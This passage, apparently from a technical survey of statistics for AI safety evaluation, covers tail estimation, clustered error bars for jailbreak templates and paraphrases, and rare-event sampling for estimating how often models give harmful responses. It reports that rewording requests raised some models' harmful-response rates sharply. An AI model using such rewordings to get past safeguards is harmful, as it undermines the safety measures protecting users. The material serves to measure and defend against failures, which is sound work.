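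The third false signal came from the choice of threshold. Zhou compared all six pairs of models on the logit scale at five thresholds, from the 95th to the 99th percentile. At the 97th, Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B met every condition except stability. Their estimates differed by 0.139, and their intervals did not overlap. No pair did so well at the other four thresholds. With 900 exceedances per model, the standard error of the difference is about 0.94 × √(2/900) = 0.044, so the difference was more than three standard errors and would have been significant in an ordinary test. But this standard error is calculated as if the generalized Pareto distribution fits exactly above the threshold, so it excludes error from a badly chosen threshold. Zhou rejected the result because Qwen's estimate changed by more than 0.05 when the threshold moved.

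### What the toxicity study leaves open

Zhou found no difference in tail shape that met all the study's conditions, but this is weak evidence that none exists. Only one pair, Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B, had means and CVaRs close enough for the test. Their tail indices differed by 0.095 at the 99th percentile, the threshold Zhou chose for the main result after seeing the data. That threshold leaves only 300 exceedances per model, fewer than the study's minimum of 500. The standard error of the difference is about 0.95 × √(2/300) = 0.078, so the 95% interval runs from −0.06 to 0.25. The data are therefore compatible with a difference more than twice the 0.10 that Zhou considered worth reporting.

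The protocol has also never confirmed a real difference between language models. Zhou tested its last condition on artificial scores with known tail indices. These scores followed a generalized Pareto distribution exactly, so the other conditions were not tested. With 1,500 exceedances per sample, the test detected a true difference of 0.15 in 90% of trials. It detected a true difference of 0.10 in less than half of trials, because about half the estimated differences fall below the required 0.10 by chance. When there was no difference, it reported one in at most 4% of trials.

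All the results come from one set of prompts. Zhou also rescored the completions by how improbable their text was under another language model. This score has no upper limit, but the goodness-of-fit test rejected every fit. Many of the highest-scoring completions were website code, boilerplate or other odd text, so the tail was a mixture of different kinds of output. A single tail index would describe such a mixture poorly and wouldn't measure harm.

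### CVaR from a fitted tail

Once an evaluator has fitted a tail, it also gives an estimate of the CVaR, including for shares too small to contain any observed scores. Troop, Godin and Yu (2021), in *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR*, start from the standard formula

CVaR = u + σ/(1 − ξ) × [1 + (s^ξ − 1)/ξ].

Here s is the share of scores above u divided by the share of interest. For the worst 1% and a threshold at the 95th percentile, s is 5. The formula requires ξ to be below 1.

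Troop and colleagues adjust the estimate to account for the gap between the real tail and the generalized Pareto distribution. They tested it on 15 heavy-tailed distributions, drawing 1,000 samples from each, with 5,000 to 50,000 observations per sample. They estimated the average of the worst 0.2%, which is 10 observations in the smallest samples and 100 in the largest. At 50,000 observations, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 93% to 95% of the time for 11 of the distributions and 73% to 89% of the time for the other four. The table shows five of the 15 distributions, and typical error is the root mean squared error.

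| Distribution | ξ | True CVaR | Average estimate, fitted tail | Typical error, fitted tail | Typical error, sample CVaR | Coverage, fitted tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fréchet (2.5) | 0.40 | 20.0 | 20.1 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 95% |
| Fréchet (1.5) | 0.67 | 189.0 | 188.9 | 19.5 | 69.4 | 89% |
| Burr (3.33, 0.45) | 0.67 | 190.2 | 189.7 | 13.8 | 128.9 | 95% |
| Burr (0.5, 3) | 0.67 | 166.2 | 135.6 | 47.7 | 124.7 | 87% |
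| Burr (0.38, 4) | 0.66 | 124.9 | 89.8 | 48.6 | 64.0 | 73% |

The fitted tail had a smaller typical error than the sample CVaR in every row, often by a wide margin. Its coverage was less dependable. It ranged from 73% to 95% across the last four distributions, which have nearly the same tail index, because some tails approach the generalized Pareto shape much more slowly than others. For the last distribution, the average estimate was 28% too low with the correction and 89% too high without it.

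Every distribution in these tests had a ξ of at least 0.4, and Troop and colleagues leave light tails to future work. Zhou's logit-scale estimates were all slightly below zero, so the published coverage figures do not apply to scores like those. For an exponential tail, the large-sample variance formula that Troop and colleagues derive can at least show what a fit to 300 prompts could achieve. As ξ approaches zero, the standard error of the fitted CVaR becomes

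σ√[(a² − 2ab + 2b² + 1)/k], where b = 1 + ln s and a = b + (ln s)²/2.

With exponential scores that have a mean of 1 and a threshold at the 95th percentile, σ is 1 and k is 15. For the worst 1%, the standard error is 0.80, compared with 0.81 for the ordinary sample CVaR, so fitting a tail barely improves the estimate. A sample of 300 prompts usually contains no scores from the worst 0.1%. The fit still gives an estimate there, but its 95% margin is ±4.6, and the true value is only 7.9. With 5,000 prompts, the margin would shrink to ±1.1, only slightly better than the ±1.2 from averaging the five highest scores.

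## Related prompts: reading questions, translations and paraphrases

The sample sizes so far assume that every prompt is an independent draw, but many evaluation sets contain clusters, which are groups of prompts that tend to succeed or fail together. A reading test has several questions about one passage, a multilingual test repeats one problem in ten languages, and a red team inserts different requests into one jailbreak template. The tenth prompt in a cluster usually adds less information than the first, so error bars calculated as if the prompts were independent are too narrow.

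### Clustered standard errors

In 2024 Miller brought clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences, to language-model evaluation. The formula starts from the ordinary standard error (SE) of an average and adds a term for related questions:

clustered SE = √[SE² + (1/n²) × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)]

Here s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over all pairs of different questions i and j in the same cluster, counting each pair in both orders. If two questions about a passage both score above average, or both below, their term in the sum is positive and increases the standard error. If scores within a cluster are unrelated, the terms roughly cancel and the ordinary standard error remains. If they are identical, each cluster counts as one observation.

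Miller calculated both standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. Dividing the number of questions by the square of the ratio of the two standard errors gives the effective sample size, the number of independent questions that would be equally informative.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered SE / ordinary SE | Effective sample size | Coverage of an ordinary 95% interval |
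|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 1,030 | 48% |
| MGSM (translated maths problems) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 710 | 70% |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 2,890 | 93% |

On DROP, the ordinary interval extends only 1.96/3.05 = 0.64 true standard errors on either side of the estimate, so it misses the true average more than half the time.

The ratio depends on the size of the clusters and on how strongly scores within a cluster are correlated. If every cluster has m prompts and this correlation is ρ, the variance rises by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, known as the design effect. MGSM has ten versions of each problem and a design effect of 1.88² = 3.5, which implies a ρ of 0.28. RACE-H has 3.3 questions per passage and a ρ of about 0.09.

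### Tools and practice since 2024

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a Python library that makes the correction easy. The library can resample whole clusters and read results from two common evaluation frameworks, lm-evaluation-harness and HELM. Users still have to choose the right function, because its Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals assume independent scores.

Some researchers have adopted the practice. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions instead of individual paraphrases. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats a prompt, its paraphrases and all the responses to them as one cluster, which reduces 195 prompt identifiers to 75 independent units in one test.

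Developers' safety reports are further behind. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) reviewed nine public documents about frontier models and found none that reported how results depended on one another. One of its examples is the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The Clopper-Pearson interval for that share is 0.33% to 3.09%. But users face the rate per response. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, and the card doesn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. The four prompts could have drawn between 4 and 20 harmful responses, which puts the rate per response between 0.24% and 1.22%. A confidence interval for that rate would have to treat the five responses to each prompt as a cluster.

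### No failures in 300 prompts from 30 templates

Little published work examines how clusters affect the tail metrics of AI evaluations, but a simple case shows how much they can matter. Suppose an evaluator writes 30 templates, makes ten prompts from each and sees no failures. If the 300 passes were independent, the rule of three would put the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 1%.

Now suppose a template either works on the model every time or never does. The ten prompts from a template then give the same result, so the evaluation has only 30 independent observations. The upper bound is the value of p that solves (1 − p)^30 = 0.05, which is 9.5%.

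An evaluator who overlooks this can easily make a false claim. If 5% of all possible templates break the model, 21% of such evaluations (0.95^30) will show no failures, and each will appear to prove a failure rate below 1%. Making 100 prompts from each template would not help. Bringing the bound down to 1% would take 299 templates.

Most templates probably fall between these extremes. A common shortcut is to divide 300 by the design effect and use the result as the sample size. Kaur warns against putting an effective sample size into the Clopper-Pearson formula, which requires a whole number of independent trials, and recommends methods that model the dependence, such as the beta-binomial. In this model each template has its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution. The probability that all ten prompts from a template pass is the product of

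1 − pM/(M + j), for j = 0 to 9, where M = (1 − ρ)/ρ.

Setting the 30th power of that product to 0.05 and solving for p gives the bound.

| Correlation within templates (ρ) | Effective sample size | Bound from the shortcut | Beta-binomial bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 158 | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 5.3% | 3.4% |
| 0.9 | 33 | 8.7% | 7.5% |
| 1 | 30 | 9.5% | 9.5% |

The shortcut is too pessimistic here because a template that fails only some of the time has ten chances to produce a failure. But the beta-binomial bound depends on the assumed beta distribution. Suppose instead that some templates fail half the time and the rest never fail. If thirty templates show no failures, up to 9.5% of templates could still be of the first kind, giving an overall failure rate of up to 4.8%. That is well above the 3.4% in the table, even though the correlation would be about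 0.48.

A clean evaluation also provides no estimate of ρ, because all the results are the same. The evaluator could borrow a value from an earlier model, with the same risk as borrowing a prior. The 9.5% bound holds whatever ρ is. Thirty clean templates limit a template's chance of at least one failure in ten prompts to 9.5%, and the chance that any particular prompt fails can't be higher than that.

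### The cluster bootstrap

The cluster bootstrap works like the percentile bootstrap but resamples whole clusters instead of single prompts. Here each resample consists of 30 templates drawn with replacement from the original 30, along with all ten prompts from each.

Suppose one template failed on all ten prompts, for an observed failure rate of 3.3%. The number of times it appears in a resample is binomial with a mean of 1, so the cluster bootstrap interval runs from 0% to 10%. Treating the prompts as independent would give a Wald interval of 1.3% to 5.4%. The cluster bootstrap is better than that, but it has the same weakness as any percentile bootstrap on 30 pass/fail observations. The Clopper-Pearson interval for one failed template in 30 is 0.1% to 17.2%.

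If all prompts from a template pass or fail together, and 5% of templates in the population fail, the cluster bootstrap interval contains the true rate of 5% when one to five of the 30 sampled templates fail. This happens in 78% of evaluations, so the interval's coverage is 78%. In nearly all the other evaluations, no template fails and the interval is 0% to 0%.

MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, reject any fixed minimum number of clusters, such as the standard minimum of about 50 that *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites. They write that inference from clustered standard errors can be fairly reliable with 20 similar clusters and unreliable with 200 dissimilar ones. In one simulation they cite, with 201 clusters and half the observations in a single cluster, tests that should have rejected a true hypothesis 5% of the time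 rejected it nearly 50% of the time. An evaluation set with one heavily reused jailbreak and many templates used once could have the same problem.

For clustered regressions, MacKinnon and colleagues prefer the wild cluster bootstrap, which is often more reliable. It applies only to regression models, so it can help with an average score but not directly with a percentile or CVaR.

### When the worst 5% comes from two templates

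The tail can contain far fewer clusters than the full evaluation. In an evaluation of 300 prompts, the worst 5% is 15 scores, which could all come from two or three templates.

Suppose every prompt from 28 templates scores 10 and every prompt from the other two scores 90. The CVaR for the worst 5% is 90. In an ordinary bootstrap, the number of 90s in a resample is binomial with a mean of 20 and a 2.5th percentile of 12, so the interval runs from (12 × 90 + 3 × 10)/15 = 74 to 90.

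The cluster bootstrap produces only three values:

| Copies of the two bad templates in a resample | Probability | CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| None | (28/30)^30 = 12.6% | 10 |
| One | 27.0% | (10 × 90 + 5 × 10)/15 = 63 |
| Two or more | 60.3% | 90 |

The interval runs from 10 to 90. It is too wide to be much use, but it reflects how little we can learn about the tail from two templates. Even this wide interval can't extend above 90, although a third bad template might have scored 100.

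If the tail contains many clusters, an evaluator could use Miller's formula instead. In large samples the CVaR behaves like an average of the amounts by which scores exceed the 95th percentile, so the evaluator can apply the formula to those amounts. The result then depends on the correlation between extreme scores, which may be higher or lower than the correlation between ordinary scores.

### The extremal index

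For the highest score, extreme value theory has its own measure of clustering. In 1983 Leadbetter, in *Extremes and Local Dependence in Stationary Sequences*, studied series in which neighbouring values depend on one another, such as daily rainfall. High values in such a series tend to come in groups. The extremal index θ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how strongly they do. As *Extremal clustering in non-stationary random sequences* (2019) explains, the average number of exceedances in a group is 1/θ. For a high score u and n observations,

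P(maximum ≤ u) ≈ F(u)^(θn),

where F(u) is the share of the population at or below u. The maximum therefore behaves like the maximum of θn independent scores. Leadbetter also found that, under general conditions, this local dependence does not change which of the three extreme value distributions the maximum approaches.

Prompts have no natural order, but templates divide them into groups. If a high threshold has 15 exceedances from three templates, the average group size is 5 and the estimate of θ is 0.2. The maximum of 300 prompts then behaves like the maximum of 60 independent prompts. If all 300 were independent, their maximum would be an upper bound on the 99th percentile with 95% confidence, but with θ at 0.2 the confidence is only 1 − 0.99^60 = 45%. Restoring it to 95% would take about 1,500 prompts with five times as many templates. The estimate of θ is itself very uncertain because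 it comes from only three templates.

*Some variations on the extremal index* (2021) notes that dependent data can also have an extremal index of 1. Prompts from one template might have similar ordinary scores even if their worst scores occur separately. The design effect for the average would then overstate the effect of clustering on the maximum.

### Twenty-five rewordings of each request

One might expect paraphrases, more than other related prompts, to succeed or fail together. Angell and colleagues had the language model Grok-3 write 25 rewordings of each StrongREJECT request, without trying to make them more effective. Grok-3 refused to reword four requests about biological hazards, leaving 309 requests and 7,725 rewordings. They then estimated each rewording's elicitation probability for three models.

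Rewording a request often changed the probability by several orders of magnitude. The middle columns of the table show one request, for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. The last two columns come from a separate check of 100 requests, with 100 responses sampled for each in the original wording and in the rewording with the highest estimate.

| Model | Probability, original wording | Probability, worst of 25 rewordings | Requests with a harmful response, original | Requests with a harmful response, worst rewording |
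|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.00009% | 19% | 5% | 31% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00001% | 28% | 11% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.02% | 45% | 17% | 64% |

The check matters because the highest of 25 noisy estimates is likely to be too high. The direct samples confirm that the worst rewordings are much more dangerous, but some of the difference may come from changes in meaning. For example, one original request describes a credit card dispute as a way to "trick" a shop into giving a refund, while its rewording leaves out the trick and asks for help to proceed legally.

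These paraphrases are far from duplicates, so counting each request once would discard a lot of information. But treating all 7,725 prompts as independent would overstate the effective sample size. With 25 prompts per request, it would be about 2,270 if ρ were 0.1 and 594 if ρ were 0.5.

Sensitivity to wording also affects which metric to report. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) recommends several measures of accuracy, including the average over wordings and a strict measure that requires consistency across them. In a safety evaluation, as with repeated responses, the average suits the case of a user who asks once, and the share of requests that fail under at least one wording suits the case of a user who keeps rephrasing.

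### Forecasting for unseen queries

For the close worst-case forecasts described in the section on 90,000 queries, Angell and colleagues randomly split these individual rewordings, rather than whole requests, into an evaluation set (30%) and a deployment set (70%). The chance that all 25 rewordings of a request land in the deployment set is about 0.7^25, or 1 in 7,500, so there is about a 96% chance that every one of the 309 requests has at least one rewording in the evaluation set. Almost all of the "unseen" queries were therefore new wordings of requests already used to make the forecast.

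This may have made the forecast look better than it would be for new requests. Suppose the only queries above some threshold are ten of the 25 rewordings of a single request. A random split puts at least one of the ten in the evaluation set 97% of the time (1 − 0.7^10). The forecast then correctly gives a high chance of finding another such query in the deployment set.

If the split kept each request's rewordings together, all ten would be on the same side. In 70% of splits they would all be in the deployment set, and the forecast would be 0% even though such a query was certain to appear. In the other 30%, the forecast would be close to 100% and the deployment set would contain none. A fairer test would use about 93 whole requests for evaluation and the other 216 for deployment.

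The forecasting formula, 1 − Fⁿ, also assumes that the new queries are independent. If F, the share of queries at or below the threshold, is 0.999, the chance that at least one of 1,000 independent queries exceeds the threshold is 63%. If the queries are clustered, with an extremal index of 0.2, the chance is 1 − 0.999^200 = 18%. Clustering makes it less likely that any query exceeds the threshold, but when one does, others tend to exceed it too.

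### Deciding whether to cluster

The 30 clean templates support a bound of either 1% or 9.5%, depending on the claim. In *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue that the data alone can't settle whether to cluster standard errors. When the concern is how the sample was drawn, clustering is justified if the population contains clusters that the sample does not.

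If the claim concerns only these 30 templates, the sample includes every cluster. The evaluator wants the failure rate over all requests that someone could insert into the templates, and has tested ten random requests in each. The 1% bound is then valid even if some templates are riskier than others, because for a given average failure rate p, the chance of no failures is at most (1 − p)^300. If the claim covers templates that other people might write, the sample consists of 30 templates and the bound is 9.5%. Claims that a model resists jailbreaks nearly always cover such templates. Even the 9.5% bound assumes that the 30 templates are a random sample of the ones attackers will use.

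Clustering standard errors by default can also be a mistake. Abadie and colleagues simulated a population of 10 million units in 100 clusters and drew 1% of the units at random, so the sample included every cluster. The effect varied between clusters, and the clustered standard error was 0.100, while the ordinary one was 0.004. Over 10,000 repetitions, the ordinary confidence intervals had accurate coverage and the clustered ones were much too wide.

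MacKinnon and colleagues instead treat the whole sample as one outcome of a random process, and the clusters reflect how that process creates correlations. They are more worried about clusters that are too small. If the same person wrote several templates, for example, clustering by template would miss what those templates have in common. They discuss a rule of thumb of trying each plausible level of clustering and using the one that gives the largest standard error. This is cautious, but it can make intervals wider than necessary.

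Prompts can also belong to two clusters at once. If an evaluator puts the same ten requests into all 30 templates, each prompt shares a template with nine others and a request with 29 others. Two-way clustering adds the variance clustered by template to the variance clustered by request, then subtracts the variance clustered by individual prompt, which would otherwise be counted twice. With only ten requests, this estimate would be unreliable. If each request fails in every template or in none, and the claim covers new requests, 300 prompts without a failure count as ten independent observations, and the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or 26%.

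## Rare-event sampling: estimating probabilities near 1 in 10,000

If a model answers a request harmfully once in 10,000 times, a sample of 500 responses has a 95% chance of containing no failure (0.9999^500). A better confidence interval would measure the resulting uncertainty more accurately but would not reduce it. The alternative is to sample in a way that makes failures common, then correct the estimate for the change in sampling.

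### Importance sampling with two outcomes

Suppose a model gives a harmful response with probability 0.0001, and an altered version of it does so with probability 0.2. Samples from the altered version contain plenty of failures, but 2,000 times too many. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each response a weight, which is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one:

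- harmful response: 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005
- harmless response: 0.9999/0.8 = 1.25

The estimate is the total weight of the harmful responses divided by the total number of responses. If 100 of 500 responses are harmful and each has a weight of 0.0005, the estimate is 100 × 0.0005/500 = 0.0001. The estimate is right on average because the altered model's probability cancels in 0.2 × (0.0001/0.2) = 0.0001.

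The weights have a variance of 0.2 × 0.0005² + 0.8 × 1.25² − 1 = 0.25. But harmless responses add nothing to the estimate, so its error depends only on how much each response adds, which is 0.0005 with probability 0.2 and zero otherwise. This amount has a variance of 0.2 × 0.0005² − 0.0001² = 4 × 10⁻⁸.

| | Original model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a response is harmful | 0.01% | 20% |
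| Amount a harmful response adds | 1 | 0.0005 |
| Variance per response | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Standard error with 500 responses, relative to the true value | 447% | 9% |

The variance is 2,500 times smaller, so 500 responses from the altered model are worth 1.25 million from the original.

With only two outcomes, the evaluator would have to know the probability being estimated to calculate the weights. But a real language model assigns a probability to every specific response, so the evaluator can weight each one without knowing the total probability of harmful responses. The weight of a long response, however, is a product of ratios, one for each token, and can vary enormously. Suppose the logarithms of the harmful responses' weights follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2. The effective number of harmful responses, which depends on the square of the average weight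 divided by the average of the squared weights, is then e⁻⁴, or 1.8%, of the actual number, so 500 harmful responses would count as about nine.

### Estimates for 313 harmful requests

Angell and colleagues sample from a version of the tested model altered internally to make harmful responses more likely, which requires access to the model's weights. If they altered it too strongly, it would mostly give responses that the original almost never gives, and the estimates would become noisy. They therefore blend the altered version with the original. They use a tenth of the requests to find the blend that gives the least variable estimates, then use that blend for all the requests.

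For each of the 313 StrongREJECT requests, the researchers compared an estimate from 1,000 altered-model responses with the failure rate in 10,000 ordinary responses, and the two generally agreed. Overall, importance sampling matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and the paper reports that 500 responses are enough to estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000. The method also worked for hallucination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), with a larger gain for sycophancy, which was rarer.

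The comparison is weakest for the rarest failures, because Angell and colleagues left out requests with no failures in the 10,000 ordinary responses. A request with a true failure probability of 1 in 10,000 has a 63% chance of being included, and if it is, its direct estimate averages 1.6 in 10,000. At 1 in 100,000, the chance is 9.5%, and the direct estimate for any included request is at least ten times too high. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, describe noise in the reference values as a real limitation of their benchmark. When a target has only five failures in the reference sample, its reference value has a standard error of 0.19 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.6.

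Importance sampling fared less well in an outside test, reported in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (Pernice and Aranguri, 2026). Pernice and Aranguri took requests that Qwen 3 4B had never complied with in 100 attempts and tried to predict which it would comply with at least once in 100,000. Their method measures how often several blends of the model and a less safe version comply, then extends the trend to the original model. It matched direct sampling with up to 30 times fewer responses and beat importance sampling. However, their version of importance sampling used only the less safe model, without the blending that Angell and colleagues rely on. The test also measured how well each method sorted requests, not how accurately it estimated probabilities.

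### When the altered model misses a way of failing

The main danger of importance sampling is that the altered model may fail in different ways from the original. Suppose the original model has two kinds of harmful response, A and B, each with a probability of 0.00005, so the total is again 0.0001. The altered model gives A 20% of the time but B only 0.05% of the time. The weights are 0.00025 for A and 0.1 for B.

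A sample of 500 responses from the altered model has a 78% chance of containing no B (0.9995^500). In that case, the estimate is about 0.00005, half the true value. Its standard error, calculated from the A responses alone, is 0.00025 × √(0.2 × 0.8/500) = 0.0000045, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.00004 to 0.00006. The interval is too narrow because the standard error leaves out the variance due to B. Since the interval misses the true value whenever the sample contains no B, its coverage is at most 22%.

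The estimate is still unbiased, but only because estimates from the other 22% of samples average nearly three times the true value. An evaluator who runs the method once will probably get an estimate that is too low, with a small error bar.

The common check of averaging the weights of all the responses, harmful and harmless, doesn't help here. The weights should average 1, and an average far from 1 indicates a problem. But even if the altered model never produced B, the expected average would be 0.99995, which is indistinguishable from 1 in a sample of 500.

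Blending in the original model means that every response it can give remains possible, so the estimate is unbiased, but a sample of a few hundred responses may still miss some kinds of failure. If half of each token's probability comes from the original model, a 100-token response could be up to 2^100 times less likely under the blend than under the original.

Extremely low estimates are therefore suspect. Angell and colleagues estimated a failure probability of 5 × 10⁻¹² for one request to Phi-4. No one could realistically check that figure by direct sampling, and it would be far too low if Phi-4 had even one likelier kind of failure that the altered model rarely produces.

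### Reallocating effort within the original model

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, generate many responses in parallel without using an altered model. They pause at intervals, use the model's internal state to judge which responses look most likely to turn harmful, and give those more continuations.

For example, suppose two of 100 half-finished responses look promising, and each of the 100 starts with a weight of 0.01. The method might replace all 100 with 50 copies drawn from the promising pair and 50 drawn from the other 98. Each promising copy then has a weight of 0.02/50 = 0.0004, and each of the others has 0.98/50 = 0.0196. If a promising copy turns harmful, it adds 0.0004 to the estimate instead of 0.01, so the method can resolve smaller probabilities.

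Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased no matter how the evaluator groups the responses. They also note that the same responses can be reused if the definition of harm changes, whereas methods that build a special sampling model for one definition may fail. But a poor grouping makes the estimate noisier, and the method generates no extra continuations for a kind of failure that looks ordinary until the last few tokens.

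### RareTrap: a product of larger probabilities

RareTrap, the method of Eshra and colleagues, searches over prompts instead of responses. It uses subset simulation, which Siu-Kui Au and James Beck introduced in 2001 to estimate small failure probabilities in engineering. The idea is to reach a rare event through a series of less rare ones. If every prompt in group C is also in group B, and every prompt in B is also in A, then P(B) = P(A) × P(B given A), and applying the same rule to C gives

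P(C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given B).

Three probabilities of one in ten multiply to one in 1,000, and each is easy to estimate from 1,000 prompts.

Eshra and colleagues mostly studied runaway responses, which waste computing power. In one test they estimated how often Olmo-3-7B writes at least 20,000 tokens:

1. They drew 1,000 random prompts and measured the responses. The longest 10% had at least 479 tokens.
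2. Starting from those 100 prompts, they made small random changes and kept a change only if the response still had at least 479 tokens. An additional acceptance rule preserves the original prompt distribution. The 900 new prompts and the 100 old ones then represent all prompts above that level.
3. The longest 10% of these responses had at least 992 tokens, so they repeated step 2 from there.
4. In the third set, 38.5% of the responses reached 20,000 tokens. The estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.385 = 0.385%.

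The test took 1,000 + 900 + 900 = 2,800 responses. The same number of random prompts would have produced about 11 runaway responses, so the gain over direct sampling was modest. The gain grows as the event becomes rarer. The estimated probability of extreme repetition by Qwen3-14B was 0.041%, from 3,700 responses. If all the prompts were independent, the estimate's relative standard error would be about √(3 × 0.009 + 0.0014) = 17%, compared with 81% for direct sampling.

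The prompts in each set after the first are not independent, because they descend from only 100 starting prompts. If the ten prompts descended from each starting prompt behaved identically, 1,000 prompts would give only as much information as 100 independent ones, and the relative standard error would be about 45%. The true figure probably lies between 17% and 45%.

According to the paper's abstract, RareTrap can work with as few as 200 evaluations. That was enough in 16 of the 40 tests on open models, where at least 10% of the first 200 random prompts caused the failure. In such cases the method stops and reports the ordinary failure rate without running subset simulation. The rarer events took 1,900 to 3,700 evaluations.

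### How far to trust RareTrap's estimates

Eshra and colleagues checked RareTrap against direct sampling in four cases, with five runs in each. The five-run average fell inside the direct sample's 95% Clopper-Pearson interval in all four cases, and so did most of the individual runs. This is encouraging, but a single run has a standard error about 2.2 times (√5) that of a five-run average. Eshra and colleagues claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities in these comparisons.

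Subset simulation can also miss a failure mode. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 contains a phrase that triggers a runaway response, while similar prompts without the phrase get short answers. The first 1,000 prompts will probably not include the phrase. The search then continues from prompts with moderately long responses and may never reach one that contains it.

Even an accurate estimate applies only to RareTrap's artificial prompts. A fixed formula converts random numbers into a string of 40 tokens from a chosen language model's vocabulary. The choice of vocabulary can greatly change how often a model gives long responses. Nemotron-Nano-9B wrote at least 20,000 tokens for 54.5% of prompts built from its own vocabulary and 0.93% of those built from Qwen3-0.6B's. The estimate also depends on the number of random inputs behind each prompt. For Qwen3-14B, doubling that number from 200 to 400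 raised the estimate from 0.33% to 1.3%, and with 100 inputs the method gave no estimate after 5,500 responses.

A developer can still use a fixed prompt distribution to compare models or check whether a repair worked. On prompts built from Qwen3-0.6B's vocabulary, the estimated chance of at least 20,000 tokens was 1.3% for GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting and 0.034% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high setting. But the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts for Claude, so the estimates partly reflect the filter.

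### Stories that occur once in a hundred trillion

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) adapt methods from statistical physics to a small model that writes children's stories. They look for stories that are unusually hard to read, and for stories with unusually high or low probabilities.

Their method makes extreme stories more common by multiplying each story's probability by e^(−λφ), where φ is a measurement of the story, such as its readability score, and λ controls how strongly the sampling favours extremes. To sample from this tilted distribution, they cut a story at a random point, have the model write a new ending, and accept or reject the result using a rule that depends on φ. They combine samples from several values of λ and weight them to recover the original probabilities. The weights depend on unknown constants, one for each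 λ, which they estimate from the same samples.

The lay summary of *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* says that 8 million generations were enough to study stories that occur about once in a hundred trillion samples. Direct sampling would need about 12 million times as many generations to expect one such story. Dorman and colleagues calculate bootstrap intervals, but nobody can check such a small probability by direct sampling. The method also needs many generations from a model that takes very little compute to run, so it would need far more compute on a large one.

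### Tail-influence sampling for CVaR

*Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) addresses the different problem of estimating the average of the worst runs of a multi-step process, such as a workflow in which a language model answers a question and then reviews its answer several times. The method works only if the evaluator can restart the process from any step.

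The method begins with a small pilot study to estimate how much the randomness at each step affects the final CVaR. If σ measures this effect for a step and n is the number of samples taken there, the variance of the CVaR estimate is approximately the sum of σ²/n over all steps. For a fixed total number of samples, this sum is smallest when n is proportional to σ. For example, with two steps whose σ values are 1 and 9 and a total of 1,000 samples, an even split gives a variance of 1/500 + 81/500 = 0.164. Taking 100 samples at the first step and 900 at the second gives 1/100 + 81/900 = 0.100, which is 39% lower.

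On CliffWalking, a standard navigation task, the method's mean squared error was 76% lower than that of complete runs with the same budget. The basic version was less reliable for language models. In six-call workflows on multiple-choice questions, it did worse than equal allocation for two of the six models. The pilot can miss a rare but important outcome, which makes the estimated influence of that step too low. If a step has a 1% chance of a severe error, for example, there is an 82% chance that 20 pilot samples will include none. Bourigault and colleagues therefore average the influence-based allocation with one based on how often the process reaches each step. This version beat equal allocation for all six models, with less than a tenth of the squared error.

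They also prove that when failures are rarer than the tail share, CVaR contains no more information than the mean. If fewer than 5% of scores are above zero and the rest are zero, the worst 5% includes every nonzero score, so the CVaR is 20 times the mean. Tail-specific sampling then has no advantage, as they found in most of their tests on financial questions.

### Guaranteed bounds on one prompt

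None of these estimates has a guaranteed interval, because a weighted sample does not have the binomial distribution that Clopper-Pearson requires. Nazeri and colleagues calculate two bounds that do have guarantees for a single prompt. One is the Clopper-Pearson interval from direct sampling. The other is a lower bound from a separate search, and it is certain to hold if the judge's verdicts are correct.

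The model assigns a known probability to every response, so the search looks for harmful responses and adds up their probabilities. The total can't exceed the true probability of harm, because any harmful responses the search misses could only raise the total. If the judge flags the opening of a response, the search also counts every possible continuation.

The bounds are very loose in the published experiments, which allowed only 1,000 generated tokens for each method. The Clopper-Pearson lower limit was always zero. The upper limit ranged from 3.8%, which corresponds to about 95 responses without a failure, to 28.4%, which corresponds to about 11. The search's best lower bound was 0.000134%, for a prompt whose upper limit was 10%, about 75,000 times higher. Many of the other lower bounds were far smaller.

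More sampling would lower the upper limit only slowly. Bringing it down to 1 in 10,000 takes about 36,900 responses without a failure (ln 0.025 / ln 0.9999). The search gives only a lower bound on the probability. It can prove that a model is not perfectly safe but not that failures are rare, so it can't reduce the number of responses needed.

### What each method leaves out

The methods differ in what they treat as random, which determines the claims they can support.

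| Method | What is random | What stays fixed | Interval and coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling (Angell and colleagues) | Responses | Request, model, judge | Coverage not checked; estimates compared with 10,000 direct responses |
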